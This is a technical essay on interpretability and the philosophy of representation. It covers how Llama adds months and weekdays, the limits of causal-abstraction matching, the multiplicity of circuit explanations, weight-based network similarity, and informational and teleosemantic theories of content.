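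The researchers used interchange interventions to find where the model does the adding. This means replacing part of a network's state on one input with the same part from another input, and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Suppose we save part of the model's state from "six months after October" and put it into the run for "two months after April". If that part holds the starting month, the model should now answer "December", because that is two months after October.

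A method called distributed alignment search finds the part to replace. It looks for a few perpendicular directions of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix R, and changes the state only along them:

h = hₒ + RRᵀ(h_c − hₒ),

where hₒ is the state in the run that the researcher alters and h_c is the saved state. Training adjusts R until the replacements have the predicted effect, while the model's own weights stay fixed. For months, the best result used 8 directions out of 4,096, and Feucht and colleagues tested them on pairs of questions left out of the training.

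A transformer keeps a separate state for each token of the prompt and produces its answer from the last token's state. Each layer contains an MLP, a block of neurons that updates each token's state separately. Just before the MLP in layer 18, replacing the starting month in the last token's state had the predicted effect 93 per cent of the time, and replacing the offset did so 97.5 per cent of the time. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but replacing the answer now worked 85 per cent of the time. The researchers found the same change at layer 18 for weekdays and hours. For plain sums, they could also replace the answer after this MLP, but they could not separate the two inputs as cleanly before it.

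The researchers next swapped states between tasks. When they put the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", whatever the question. Such swaps produced the predicted month about as often as the model answers months questions correctly by itself. When they instead put the state from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model tended to output 14. Across all the months questions, the model never answered the sum with a month, and it gave the predicted number in just over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114.

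So the model had computed 6 + 8 = 14 before arriving at February. The state also distinguishes sums that lead to the same month. Sums of 9 and 21 both give September, but their states produce different numbers in a plain sum. The exchange often revealed the correct sum even when the model got the month wrong. For example, the model gave the wrong answer for twenty months after October, but the exchange revealed the correct sum, 30.

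Only a few neurons in layer 18 do most of this work. Feucht and colleagues selected the neurons whose output lay largely along the directions that hold the answer to a plain sum, with a cut-off they chose by eye. This gave 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP. Applying the same cut-off to the other tasks gave 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28, and 26 for hours, of which 25 were among them. The researchers then switched off either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer's MLP. (The starting accuracies in this experiment differ slightly from those above.)

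| Task | Accuracy with all neurons | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in this MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, offsets 1 to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, offsets 1 to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, offsets 1 to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% |

The neurons fall into groups, and each group's activity repeats at a fixed interval, or period, as the sum increases. A neuron with period 10, for example, responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24. The neurons with period T together place a sum s on a circle at an angle of about 360s/T degrees. The sum 14 is at 0 degrees on the circle for period 2, 288 degrees for period 5 and 144 degrees for period 10. These periods suit decimal numbers, whereas a calculation on a circle of the twelve months would have period 12.

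The numbers 4, 14 and 24 have the same positions on all three circles, so with these circles alone the model could not choose between April, February and December. It also needs a longer period. The 28 neurons include groups with periods of 20, 50 and 100, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cut-off excluded others.

To test whether later layers use these circles, the researchers trained linear probes on plain addition problems to read positions on the circles, then used the probes' directions to steer the model on the other tasks. "Four months after March" gives a sum of 7, so moving the model's state to the positions for 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, steering towards a chosen sum produced the matching month. However, they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their normal size, and steering mostly failed on some questions, such as "three months after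 January". The later layers probably rely on other information too.

### The calendar circle and the adding step

Feucht and colleagues also looked for the circles that Engels and colleagues had reported. They found the weekday circle in layer after layer at the token that names the weekday. But at the last token, where the addition takes place, they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined its two inputs.

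Llama's mistakes also suggest that it adds numbers instead of rotating a circle. If it rotated a circle, four months after November would be no harder than four months after January. With offsets of up to twelve months, 66 questions have an answer in the same calendar year, and Llama answered all of them correctly. The other 78 run past December, and its overall accuracy implies that it got only about 52 right. A model that computes a sum of 14 still has to convert it to February, and Llama often fails at this step.

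The months network and Llama could thus have circles of the same shape, with the months in the same order, but use them differently. Rotating the circle produces the answer in the months network, whereas Llama's circle matches the calendar by joining December to January, but that link does not help with the addition. A structural match between a model and the world can therefore fail to explain the model's success. This matters if content depends on an exploited correspondence, which is a match that a system uses.

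The circle may still be useful. Layer 18 must get the number 8 for August from somewhere, probably from the state at the word "August", which contains the circle. The circle might also matter for questions that Feucht and colleagues didn't ask, such as how many months lie between July and September. They studied only one model in this detail, and they didn't work out how its later layers convert the sum into a month.

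### Fourteen or February

In the exchange between tasks, the same intermediate state after layer 18 leads to "14" in one context and "February" in another, so its structure alone does not determine which of the two it represents.

Someone who thinks shared structure shows a shared concept could reply that the state always represents a number, which later layers convert into a month when the question calls for one. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes the mechanism this way, as a base-10 "calculator" that the model uses after translating months into ordinary numbers. On this view, the two contexts share content as well as structure, and the outputs differ only because of the conversion.

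The evidence favours this reply over the claim that the state represents February. If the state represented only the month, it would not distinguish 9 from 21, and nothing in the calendar repeats every ten months.

But the structure alone does not show that the state represents a number. It could represent the fourteenth month counted from the start of the year, which is February of the following year. This reading also distinguishes 9 from 21, and counting months without starting again at January has the same structure as adding whole numbers. The decimal periods suggest that the model learned the mechanism from written numbers, but such a mechanism could still be used to count months, as people do with decimal calculators. The better reason to prefer the number reading is that the same neurons also handle hours, weekdays and plain sums. A comparison of shapes would miss this because it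 does not examine how the model uses the neurons.

The number reading also fits weekdays less well. When Feucht and colleagues put states from weekday questions into plain sums, the results were four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 and not 1. In the steering experiment, counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2, gave the most consistent results. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The relation "three days after" can't determine Monday's number, since it holds between the same days whichever number Monday has. The internal gap therefore remains even if the state always represents a number.

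A defender could add that the rest of the model's state records what the number counts. The content "fourteen months" would then be spread over several parts of the network, with the adding mechanism supplying only the "fourteen". This is plausible, but then a match between two networks' adding mechanisms could show at most that they share this component, not that they share the concept of a month.

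### Steering along the weekday circle

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found a closer connection between the circle and the model's answers in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They used similar questions but studied layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, near the output. They averaged the states of all questions with the same answer, which gave seven points for the weekdays, and fitted a smooth closed curve through them. They also took the square roots of the model's output probabilities, so that straight-line distance became a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and fitted a second curve to the results.

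Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. The weekday figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two loops with seven roughly evenly spaced points in the same order would have a correlation near 1. The steering experiments are stronger evidence. When the researchers moved the state from one weekday to another along the activation curve, probability passed through the days between them in order. When they moved it in a straight line, which cuts across the middle of the loop, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. For weekdays, the outputs were an average distance of 0.34 from the output curve when the state followed the activation curve, compared with 0.93 when it moved in a straight line.

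In the reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for states that would produce it. The states they found lay closer to the activation curve than the straight line did. They conclude that the geometries of the states and outputs reflect the same organisation of concepts.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, asked whether the stretches of curve between the weekdays represent anything. They fitted their curve in the same way but used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and steered at the weekday's own token in layer 2. As they moved the state around the curve at a steady speed, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays.

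They also measured how strongly a tiny change in the layer-2 state affected layer 28. For changes along the curve, the effect was 3.7 times as large at points between weekdays as at the weekdays themselves. Across all directions, it was only 1.12 times as large. Gupta and colleagues regard low sensitivity as a sign that the model normally produces that state, but acknowledge that this link needs more study.

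Gupta and colleagues' search for inputs that might fill the gaps is more persuasive. Engels and colleagues had reported that words for early or late times of day shift a weekday's state towards the neighbouring day, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues also found these shifts, but clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring weekdays are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Steering the weekday's state halfway to its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Steering it by the same amount along a different direction, computed from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

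Uncertainty about the day did not produce states in the gaps between weekdays either. In sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the two days became closer to equally likely. This is clearest for days two or three apart, because the clusters for neighbouring days are too close to separate well. In ordinary web text, the states also formed seven clusters once the researchers had removed the shift that each context applied equally to all seven weekdays.

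### Whether the findings conflict

Most of the apparent disagreement disappears once we separate the places in Llama 3.1 8B where each group looked:

| Place in the model | Finding |
|---|---|
| Weekday token, layer 2 | Steering along the circle changes the output in steps (Gupta and colleagues) |
| Last token, layer 18 | The model adds in base 10, with no weekday circle (Feucht and colleagues) |
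| Last token, layers 22 to 25 | A circle for the answer becomes detectable (Feucht and colleagues) |
| Last token, layer 28 | Steering along the circle changes the output smoothly (Wurgaft and colleagues) |

Gupta and colleagues checked this by repeating their experiment with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. Steering at the weekday token still changed the output in steps, while steering at the last token in layers near the output changed it smoothly. Steering at the weekday token succeeded about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 onward. At the last token, it began to work only around layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues had located the addition. A change at layer 28 passes through few later layers, so a small change in the state produces a small change in the probabilities. A change at layer 2 passes through many more, which can amplify some differences and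 suppress others.

The groups still disagree about what the circle means. Wurgaft and colleagues treat positions along it as natural states of the model, while Gupta and colleagues argue that only the seven weekdays have a clear meaning. The smooth steering does not settle this, because both curves that Wurgaft and colleagues compared are interpolations between the weekdays. If a halfway state produces a halfway output, the two interpolations agree, but the model may never enter such a state by itself.

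Wurgaft and colleagues also say that they manipulated only outputs, not the intermediate quantities the model uses to compute them. Their result is therefore compatible with the base-10 adding step. Several researchers, including Feucht, worked on both studies. In a comparison of two models' weekday circles, the layer and token matter as much as the shape. In Llama, the circle can reflect the day in the question at one token and the answer at another, while the step that computes the answer from that day doesn't use the circle.

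## Which algorithm a circuit computes

Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at either a high or a low voltage, and the output is high only when both inputs are high. If we read high as 1 and low as 0, the gate computes AND, since its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If we read high as 0 and low as 1, the same gate computes OR.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading high as 1 (AND) | Reading high as 0 (OR) |
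|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

An engineer can use the gate for either purpose, and no measurement of its voltages would show which one she intended. A researcher who wants to know which algorithm part of a neural network runs faces the same ambiguity. Also, even when the meaning of the inputs and outputs is settled, several algorithms may fit the intermediate states.

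### The rock that runs every program

A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and any input. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary object, even a rock, implements every finite automaton that takes no input. One such automaton alternates between two states, A and B. The atoms of a rock never return to exactly the same arrangement, so over six seconds the rock passes through six different physical states, s₁ to s₆. If we define A as "s₁, s₃ or s₅" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, just as the automaton does.

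Putnam made a more limited claim about automata with inputs and outputs. A rock does not produce the right outputs, but he argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton that has them, however much the automata differ in their intermediate steps.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that an object implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from states it did not enter. An automaton's rule covers every state, including those the machine never enters on a particular run, but Putnam's definitions cover only the six states the rock entered. If someone had warmed the rock, it would have been in a seventh state, and the definitions do not determine whether that state counts as A or B or what should follow it.

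He found that this requirement is still too weak, because an object with a clock and a dial can meet it for any automaton that takes no inputs. He therefore preferred automata whose states have several parts. To implement one of these, an object needs a separate physical component for each part, and the components must affect one another as the automaton's rule specifies.

The gate meets Chalmers's conditions under both readings. Each of its three voltages is a separate component, and the table covers every combination of inputs, including any that never occur in use. His reply excludes the rock but does not settle whether the gate computes AND or OR.

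### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

Interpretability researchers have a practical test that resembles Chalmers's requirement. It comes from causal abstraction, a framework that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes and criticises. In this framework, an algorithm is a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones. A network implements the algorithm if some alignment map translates the network's states into values of those variables, and if changing a state has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable.

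In one of their tasks, the input consists of four vectors, x₁ to x₄, and the network has to compute

(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄).

The answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm computes two variables, *left* (whether x₁ equals x₂) and *right* (whether x₃ equals x₄), and then compares them.

Suppose both pairs match in the first input, but only the right pair matches in the second. If we run the algorithm on the first input but give *left* its value from the second, the answer changes from true to false. The corresponding change in the network is an interchange intervention like those Feucht and colleagues made in Llama. The researcher replaces the coordinates that the alignment map φ assigns to *left* with their values from the second input. The inverse map φ⁻¹ then turns the result back into a network state, and the network should now answer false.

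Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the network gives the same answer as the altered algorithm. The researcher trains φ on some interventions and measures IIA on others. Feucht and colleagues restricted φ to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction on φ, a perfect match always exists under five assumptions:

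1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
3. Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each variable of the algorithm and leave at least one unused in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

If a network satisfies these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the same task is an abstraction of it, whatever its weights are. The second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail when a language model's last layer is so narrow that some words can never be its top prediction, though this seems rare in practice.

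XOR is a small example of how the proof works. It gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. One algorithm for it first computes v = a AND b, then returns (a OR b) AND NOT v. By the second assumption, a layer has a different state for each of the four combinations of a and b. Let φ translate each state into the values of v, a and b.

Suppose we now put v = 1 from the input (1, 1) into the run for (0, 1). The algorithm's output becomes (0 OR 1) AND NOT 1, which is 0. No input produces the combination "v = 1, record (0, 1)", so we can choose which state φ⁻¹ assigns to it. We choose an unused state from which the network outputs 0. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Once we do this for every combination that no input produces, φ passes all the tests. A different φ would pass them for an algorithm that computes a OR b first. Neither construction requires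 knowing how the network computes XOR.

The full proof works layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to keep the record. Its conclusion closely resembles Putnam's more limited claim, because the network has to give the right outputs but its internal steps can be anything. Like Newman's construction, the proof produces the match by defining a suitable relation instead of finding one.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

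A map may exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps of increasing complexity. These ranged from linear maps, the simplest non-trivial kind, to neural networks built so that each step could be reversed.

On the task with four vectors, a small three-layer network answered more than 99 per cent of questions correctly. With linear maps, the IIA of the *left* and *right* algorithm fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the two variables are no longer separate there. With the complex maps, it was near its maximum in every layer. The complex maps also reached more than 80 per cent when the network's weights were still random. However, no map did better than about 50 per cent for a third algorithm, which copies x₁ and computes everything else in one step. Further tests suggested that the maps were too small for that algorithm,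 so these experiments did not achieve everything the theorem guarantees.

They then studied language models completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The models came from the Pythia family and had from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

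Models of every size reached an IIA of 100 per cent with random weights, even though an untrained model cannot identify who should receive the mango. The map learns to pick states from which that particular model happens to output the right name, so the score reflects the map's training rather than an ability of the model. The same can happen in model stitching when a researcher trains the connecting map only to produce correct final answers.

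The perfect score depended on the training and test sentences sharing names. When they shared none, the IIA on the test sentences was low. A researcher who requires maps to work on new names could therefore reject these maps, at least on this task. The theorem establishes that a map exists but leaves open whether training can find one that works on new inputs.

### What the restriction to linear maps assumes

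The proof in the XOR example depended on choosing where φ⁻¹ sends each unnatural combination, and a rotation leaves no such choice. Once a researcher has chosen the directions for a variable, vector arithmetic determines the state that results from every swap, and the response to that state depends only on the network. A random network is unlikely to respond as the algorithm predicts for thousands of swaps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training and came close to 100 per cent only at the end. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100 per cent from the start, long before the model began to learn the task.

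The restriction depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each variable in a linear subspace. A subspace can have several dimensions, so Llama's weekday circle is compatible with the hypothesis. But suppose a network marked a variable as true by placing the state far from the origin, in any direction, and as false by placing it close to the origin. Later layers could use this, but a linear test would miss it. Sutter and colleagues cite Csordás and colleagues (2024), who found recurrent networks that store sequences in a non-linear way.

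Linear maps match the weighted sums with which each layer begins, but layers can also use information that takes several steps to extract. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for this task but say they cannot justify this formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even these maps can learn part of the task. There is no principled way to choose a limit between linear maps, which may miss real algorithms, and unrestricted maps, which find every algorithm in every network.

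In an earlier criticism of causal abstraction, Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping part of a state can change a model's output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues had already defended the method in 2024, replying that this may be a fault of particular ways of evaluating it. Their reply does not apply to the theorem, which would hold even with flawless evaluation.

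*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts the result and proposes a safeguard. Its title refers to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social judgement in a dead fish. The safeguard is to compare every finding with an untrained baseline, as similarity scores also require, and count only the difference. By this standard, the linear map provides some evidence about the Pythia model, but the eight-layer map provides none because it does just as well on the untrained model. The safeguard can't be used to decide between two algorithms if both fit the trained network better than the untrained one.

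### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possibility, to see how often several algorithms fit. Their main example computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They analyzed it in two ways, corresponding to the two main strategies in the field.

The first strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. The researchers cut every possible circuit out of the network and ran it alone, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then assigned a logic gate to each neuron of a circuit, in every way consistent with the activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If we count every activation above 0.25 as a 1, the neuron computes OR, and if we count only those above 0.75,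 it computes AND. Later neurons rule out some of these choices, but an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit remained, or 45,543 in total.

The second strategy is to choose an algorithm and look for it in the network. There are 56 formulas for XOR with the permitted gates and depth. Méloux and colleagues tested two of them and found 159 ways to match a formula to groups of neurons with perfect IIA, including some for both formulas. They used no complicated alignment maps, so the problem does not come only from the freedom that Sutter and colleagues exploited.

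The counts grew quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 interpretations by the first strategy and 8 matches by the second. With five, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the counts, but not to one.

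These totals overstate the number of different algorithms, because they include the same algorithm more than once when it occupies different neurons, and two circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. But Méloux and colleagues also excluded interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, to avoid trivial duplicates, so including the ambiguity between AND and OR would increase the totals.

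It is unclear how far this extends to large models, where nobody can check every circuit. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers examined only the last few layers and found 3,209 working circuits there. They suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them help people predict or control a network. But the lack of a unique answer is a problem for inferring a shared concept from a shared algorithm, since two networks could share one of their algorithms and differ in another.

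### Different circuits in larger models

Two studies from 2026 tested whether circuits that look different in a language model also work differently. Both used automatic methods that remove connections between the model's components and keep those that matter most for a task.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy sequences. Given "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should continue with D. The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger, which might suggest that the models copy rare words by a separate mechanism.

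Further tests did not support this. Connections found only with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups kept at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers could also swap internal states between common and rare words without disrupting the copying. Repeated extractions with the same group of words gave different circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the circuits for the two rules. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many circuits that do the same job. They did not examine differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component.

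Mahale (2026) reached a less reassuring result in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a single-author preprint on GPT-2 small and the task with the two names. Mahale kept the model and the task fixed and varied the analyst's choices, such as how to switch off a connection or measure the damage, using only settings from published implementations. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections. The most common description placed the behaviour mainly in the model's early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

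Mahale also checked whether the circuits succeeded on the same sentences. Two circuits agreed 60 per cent of the time, but circuits with the same accuracy will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The agreement score was 0.015, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues, since circuits that do the same job should succeed and fail together.

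The figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, about a third produced one with only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and accuracy was as low as 51 per cent. Circuits that are wrong about half the time do not explain how the model succeeds, so disagreement between them reveals little about its mechanism. The most accurate circuits were right 95 per cent of the time and agreed on 92 per cent of sentences. Their kappa was also low, which means they failed on different sentences, but they could still use the same mechanism on the many sentences that both got right.

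The two results are therefore compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues held the method fixed and tested whether the circuits could replace one another, while Mahale varied the method and did not swap internal states. Together, they show that a difference between two published circuit diagrams is poor evidence that the models use different algorithms. They also weaken the case that models with matching diagrams share an algorithm, since the match may depend on both analysts having chosen the same settings.

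### Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

If nobody can say which algorithm a network runs, it may still be possible to say whether two networks run the same one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, called Congruity, estimates this by comparing each network with variants of itself:

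1. Make variants of each network by altering components that do not matter for the task, so that the algorithm should stay the same.
2. Run all the networks on the same inputs, and measure how well a linear map can translate the internal states of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether a variant of the first network is closer to another of its variants than to a variant of the second network.
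4. Do the same starting from the second network, and repeat both comparisons many times.

If the networks share an algorithm, a variant's nearest relative should come from either side about equally often. Let p and q be the shares of the two comparisons in which a network's own variant is at least as close. The score is then

Congruity = 1 − |p + q − 1|.

It is 1 when p and q are both one half, and 0 when a network's own variants are always closer.

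Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct order, and two count the numbers to detect repeats. They turned each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants with different weights and architectures. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so it also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

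To test real models, Sun and Toneva returned to the sentences with two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium use one circuit for this task and that the Pythia models use another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. This fits the earlier findings, but models in a family also have similar architectures and training data, which could make their internal states similar whatever algorithm they use. In another experiment, they compared GPT-2 predicting ordinary text with GPT-2 identifying parts of speech. The score was 0.48 before they singled out any kind of word for which the two tasks should be alike, so using the same model for both tasks may be enough to produce a substantial score. The variants also depend on knowing which components matter, and Mahale's results suggest that analysts would disagree about that.

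Sun and Toneva support the test with two inequalities. Write d for the distance between the two algorithms, measured through all their implementations, and r for the difference between the networks' internal states. Let κ₁ and κ₂ be how far apart two implementations of the same algorithm can lie. Then

(r − e)/(ℓ + 1) ≤ d ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + e′,

where e and e′ collect errors of approximation, and ℓ limits how strongly a change in a circuit can affect the internal states. Similar states are good evidence for similar algorithms only if κ₁ and κ₂ are small. If alignment maps are unrestricted, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues makes every circuit an implementation of every algorithm, and the upper limit becomes useless.

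The condition is demanding even with restricted maps. If two networks add on circles of different frequencies, their states are not linearly related, although McCracken and colleagues count them as running the same algorithm. Altering a network's unimportant components would produce variants with the same frequency as the original, so Congruity would probably treat the two networks as different.

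The test would make the opposite judgement about the months and pitches networks. Their weights are identical, and if a researcher pairs their inputs by position, nothing distinguishes the variants of one from the variants of the other, so the score would be about 1. The definition behind the test leads to the same result, because any network that implements the addition of months also implements the addition of semitones. A high score therefore doesn't show what the algorithm is about, though this isn't a fault in a test for shared algorithms. Interchange intervention accuracy has the same limit, because a researcher who decides that output 1 means February will get the same score as one who decides that it means C sharp.

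### Comparing networks by their weights

All these tests depend on a sample of inputs and can miss a difference that appears only on others. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, published a measure in May 2026 that requires no sample. It works only for networks in which multiplication replaces functions such as ReLU. A typical layer computes

f(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

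where L, R and D are matrices of weights and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each output of such a layer is a polynomial in the inputs, and a stack of layers computes a longer polynomial. A table called a tensor holds all its coefficients.

Different weights can give the same polynomial. To compute 6xy, for example, a layer can multiply 2x by 3y or 6x by y. Tensor similarity ignores such differences because it compares the polynomials. With one form of the measure, the similarity of two networks f and g is

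sim(f, g) = E[f(x)·g(x)] / √(E[‖f(x)‖²] · E[‖g(x)‖²]),

where E is the average over random inputs from a standard normal distribution. The average can be worked out exactly from the weights, layer by layer, without running the networks. The similarity is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other.

This makes tensor similarity sensitive to rare behaviour. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise house numbers, then added a backdoor that made it label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. Comparisons on normal pictures missed the change, but tensor similarity detected it and traced it to the output for 9. Tensor similarity also showed that the weights of a network learning modular addition kept reorganising after the network had begun to answer new questions perfectly.

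The guarantee covers only what a network computes, so two networks that reach the same polynomial by different steps have a similarity of 1, even though Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues present the measure as a way to verify that two parts of a network follow the same internal logic. To find the difference in steps, a researcher would have to compare the networks' parts separately. The measure does not apply to today's ordinary language models, and its inventors doubt that an efficient measure with the same advantages is possible for them.

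The measure also cannot detect a change of meaning. If 0 stands for low voltage and 1 for high, the gate at the start of this section computes the polynomial xy. Its similarity to itself is 1, even if one engineer uses it as AND and another uses it as OR. The measure can also give a negative score to two gates with the same meaning. A gate whose output is high when at least one input is high computes x + y − xy, and by the formula its similarity to the first gate is −1/√3, or about −0.58. Yet an engineer who reads high as 0 can use this second gate as AND, just as her colleague uses the first gate as AND by reading high as 1.

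## What could fix meaning besides structure

One engineer can use a gate as AND while another uses the same gate as OR. Many philosophers explain content partly by facts beyond structure, such as this difference in use, the causes of a state, its history or the task it serves. Others hold that structure alone is enough if it is rich enough.

### What a state responds to

Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature. According to informational theories, a state represents something it carries information about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that this would explain why probes seem relevant to representation. If a probe can predict a property Z from a network's states h, the states carry information about Z. The amount is

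I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h),

where H(Z) measures our uncertainty about Z before we look at the state, and H(Z|h) measures what remains afterwards.

Suppose the months network runs in a scheduling program that reads the month from the computer's clock, and the pitches network runs in a synthesiser that reads notes from a keyboard. If all twelve months are equally likely, H(Z) is log₂ 12, or about 3.58 bits. In the scheduling program, the network's state identifies the month, so it carries all 3.58 bits. The same state in the synthesiser carries information about the note and none about the month, so identical networks can differ in content. But if someone only feeds them made-up questions, token 7 is no more common in August than in February, and neither network carries information about the current month.

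The main difficulty for these theories is explaining error. Suppose a state responds to dogs, but also to foxes at dusk. We would like to say that it sometimes represents a fox as a dog. But the state indicates "a dog or a fox at dusk" more reliably than it indicates "a dog". If a state represents whatever it responds to, this one represents "a dog or a fox at dusk", and its response to the fox is correct. The same reasoning makes every mistake a correct response, because whatever caused it can be added to what the state represents. This is the disjunction problem that Landau and Keren raised against inferences from aligned activations.

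Fodor's solution was to ask which response depends on the other. Foxes cause the state only because dogs do, but dogs would still cause it if foxes didn't, so the state is about dogs. This test is hard to apply to a neural network, where the same weights may produce both responses and a change that removes one may remove the other. Fred Dretske, an informational theorist, eventually explained error differently, by appealing to what a state has the function of indicating.

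### What a state is for

A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory explains error in representation similarly. One part of an organism produces a sign, and another part, the consumer, acts on it. Such actions sometimes helped the organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and the sign represents the condition that explains why they helped. Philosophers call theories of this kind teleosemantic.

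Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses the example of a frog that snaps at little black flying things. Evolution preserved this habit because such things tended to be flies, so a frog that catches something else has made a mistake. This evolutionary history rules out "fly or anything that looks like one" as what the frog represents. It is less clear whether it favours "fly" over "nutritious object", since both help explain why the habit survived.

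Millikan also requires signs to be isomorphic to what they represent. She sometimes calls isomorphism the basic representing relation and uses function only to explain error, which would give structure the leading role again. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, argues that in her theory function does all the work of determining content and isomorphism does none. He imagines two codes that honeybees might use to tell each other how far to fly for nectar:

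| Waggles in the dance | Regular code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

Both codes are isomorphisms, because in each one adding a waggle corresponds to some operation on the distances. In the scrambled code, that operation takes 75 to 300, 300 to 60, 60 to 150 and 150 to 100. It follows no simple rule, but neither did the relation that Newman's construction produced. If the bees had reacted to dances by flying the scrambled distances, and had found nectar there, the scrambled code would have helped them survive and would give the dances their content. The bees' reactions and the history of their success therefore determine which isomorphism gives the dances their content.

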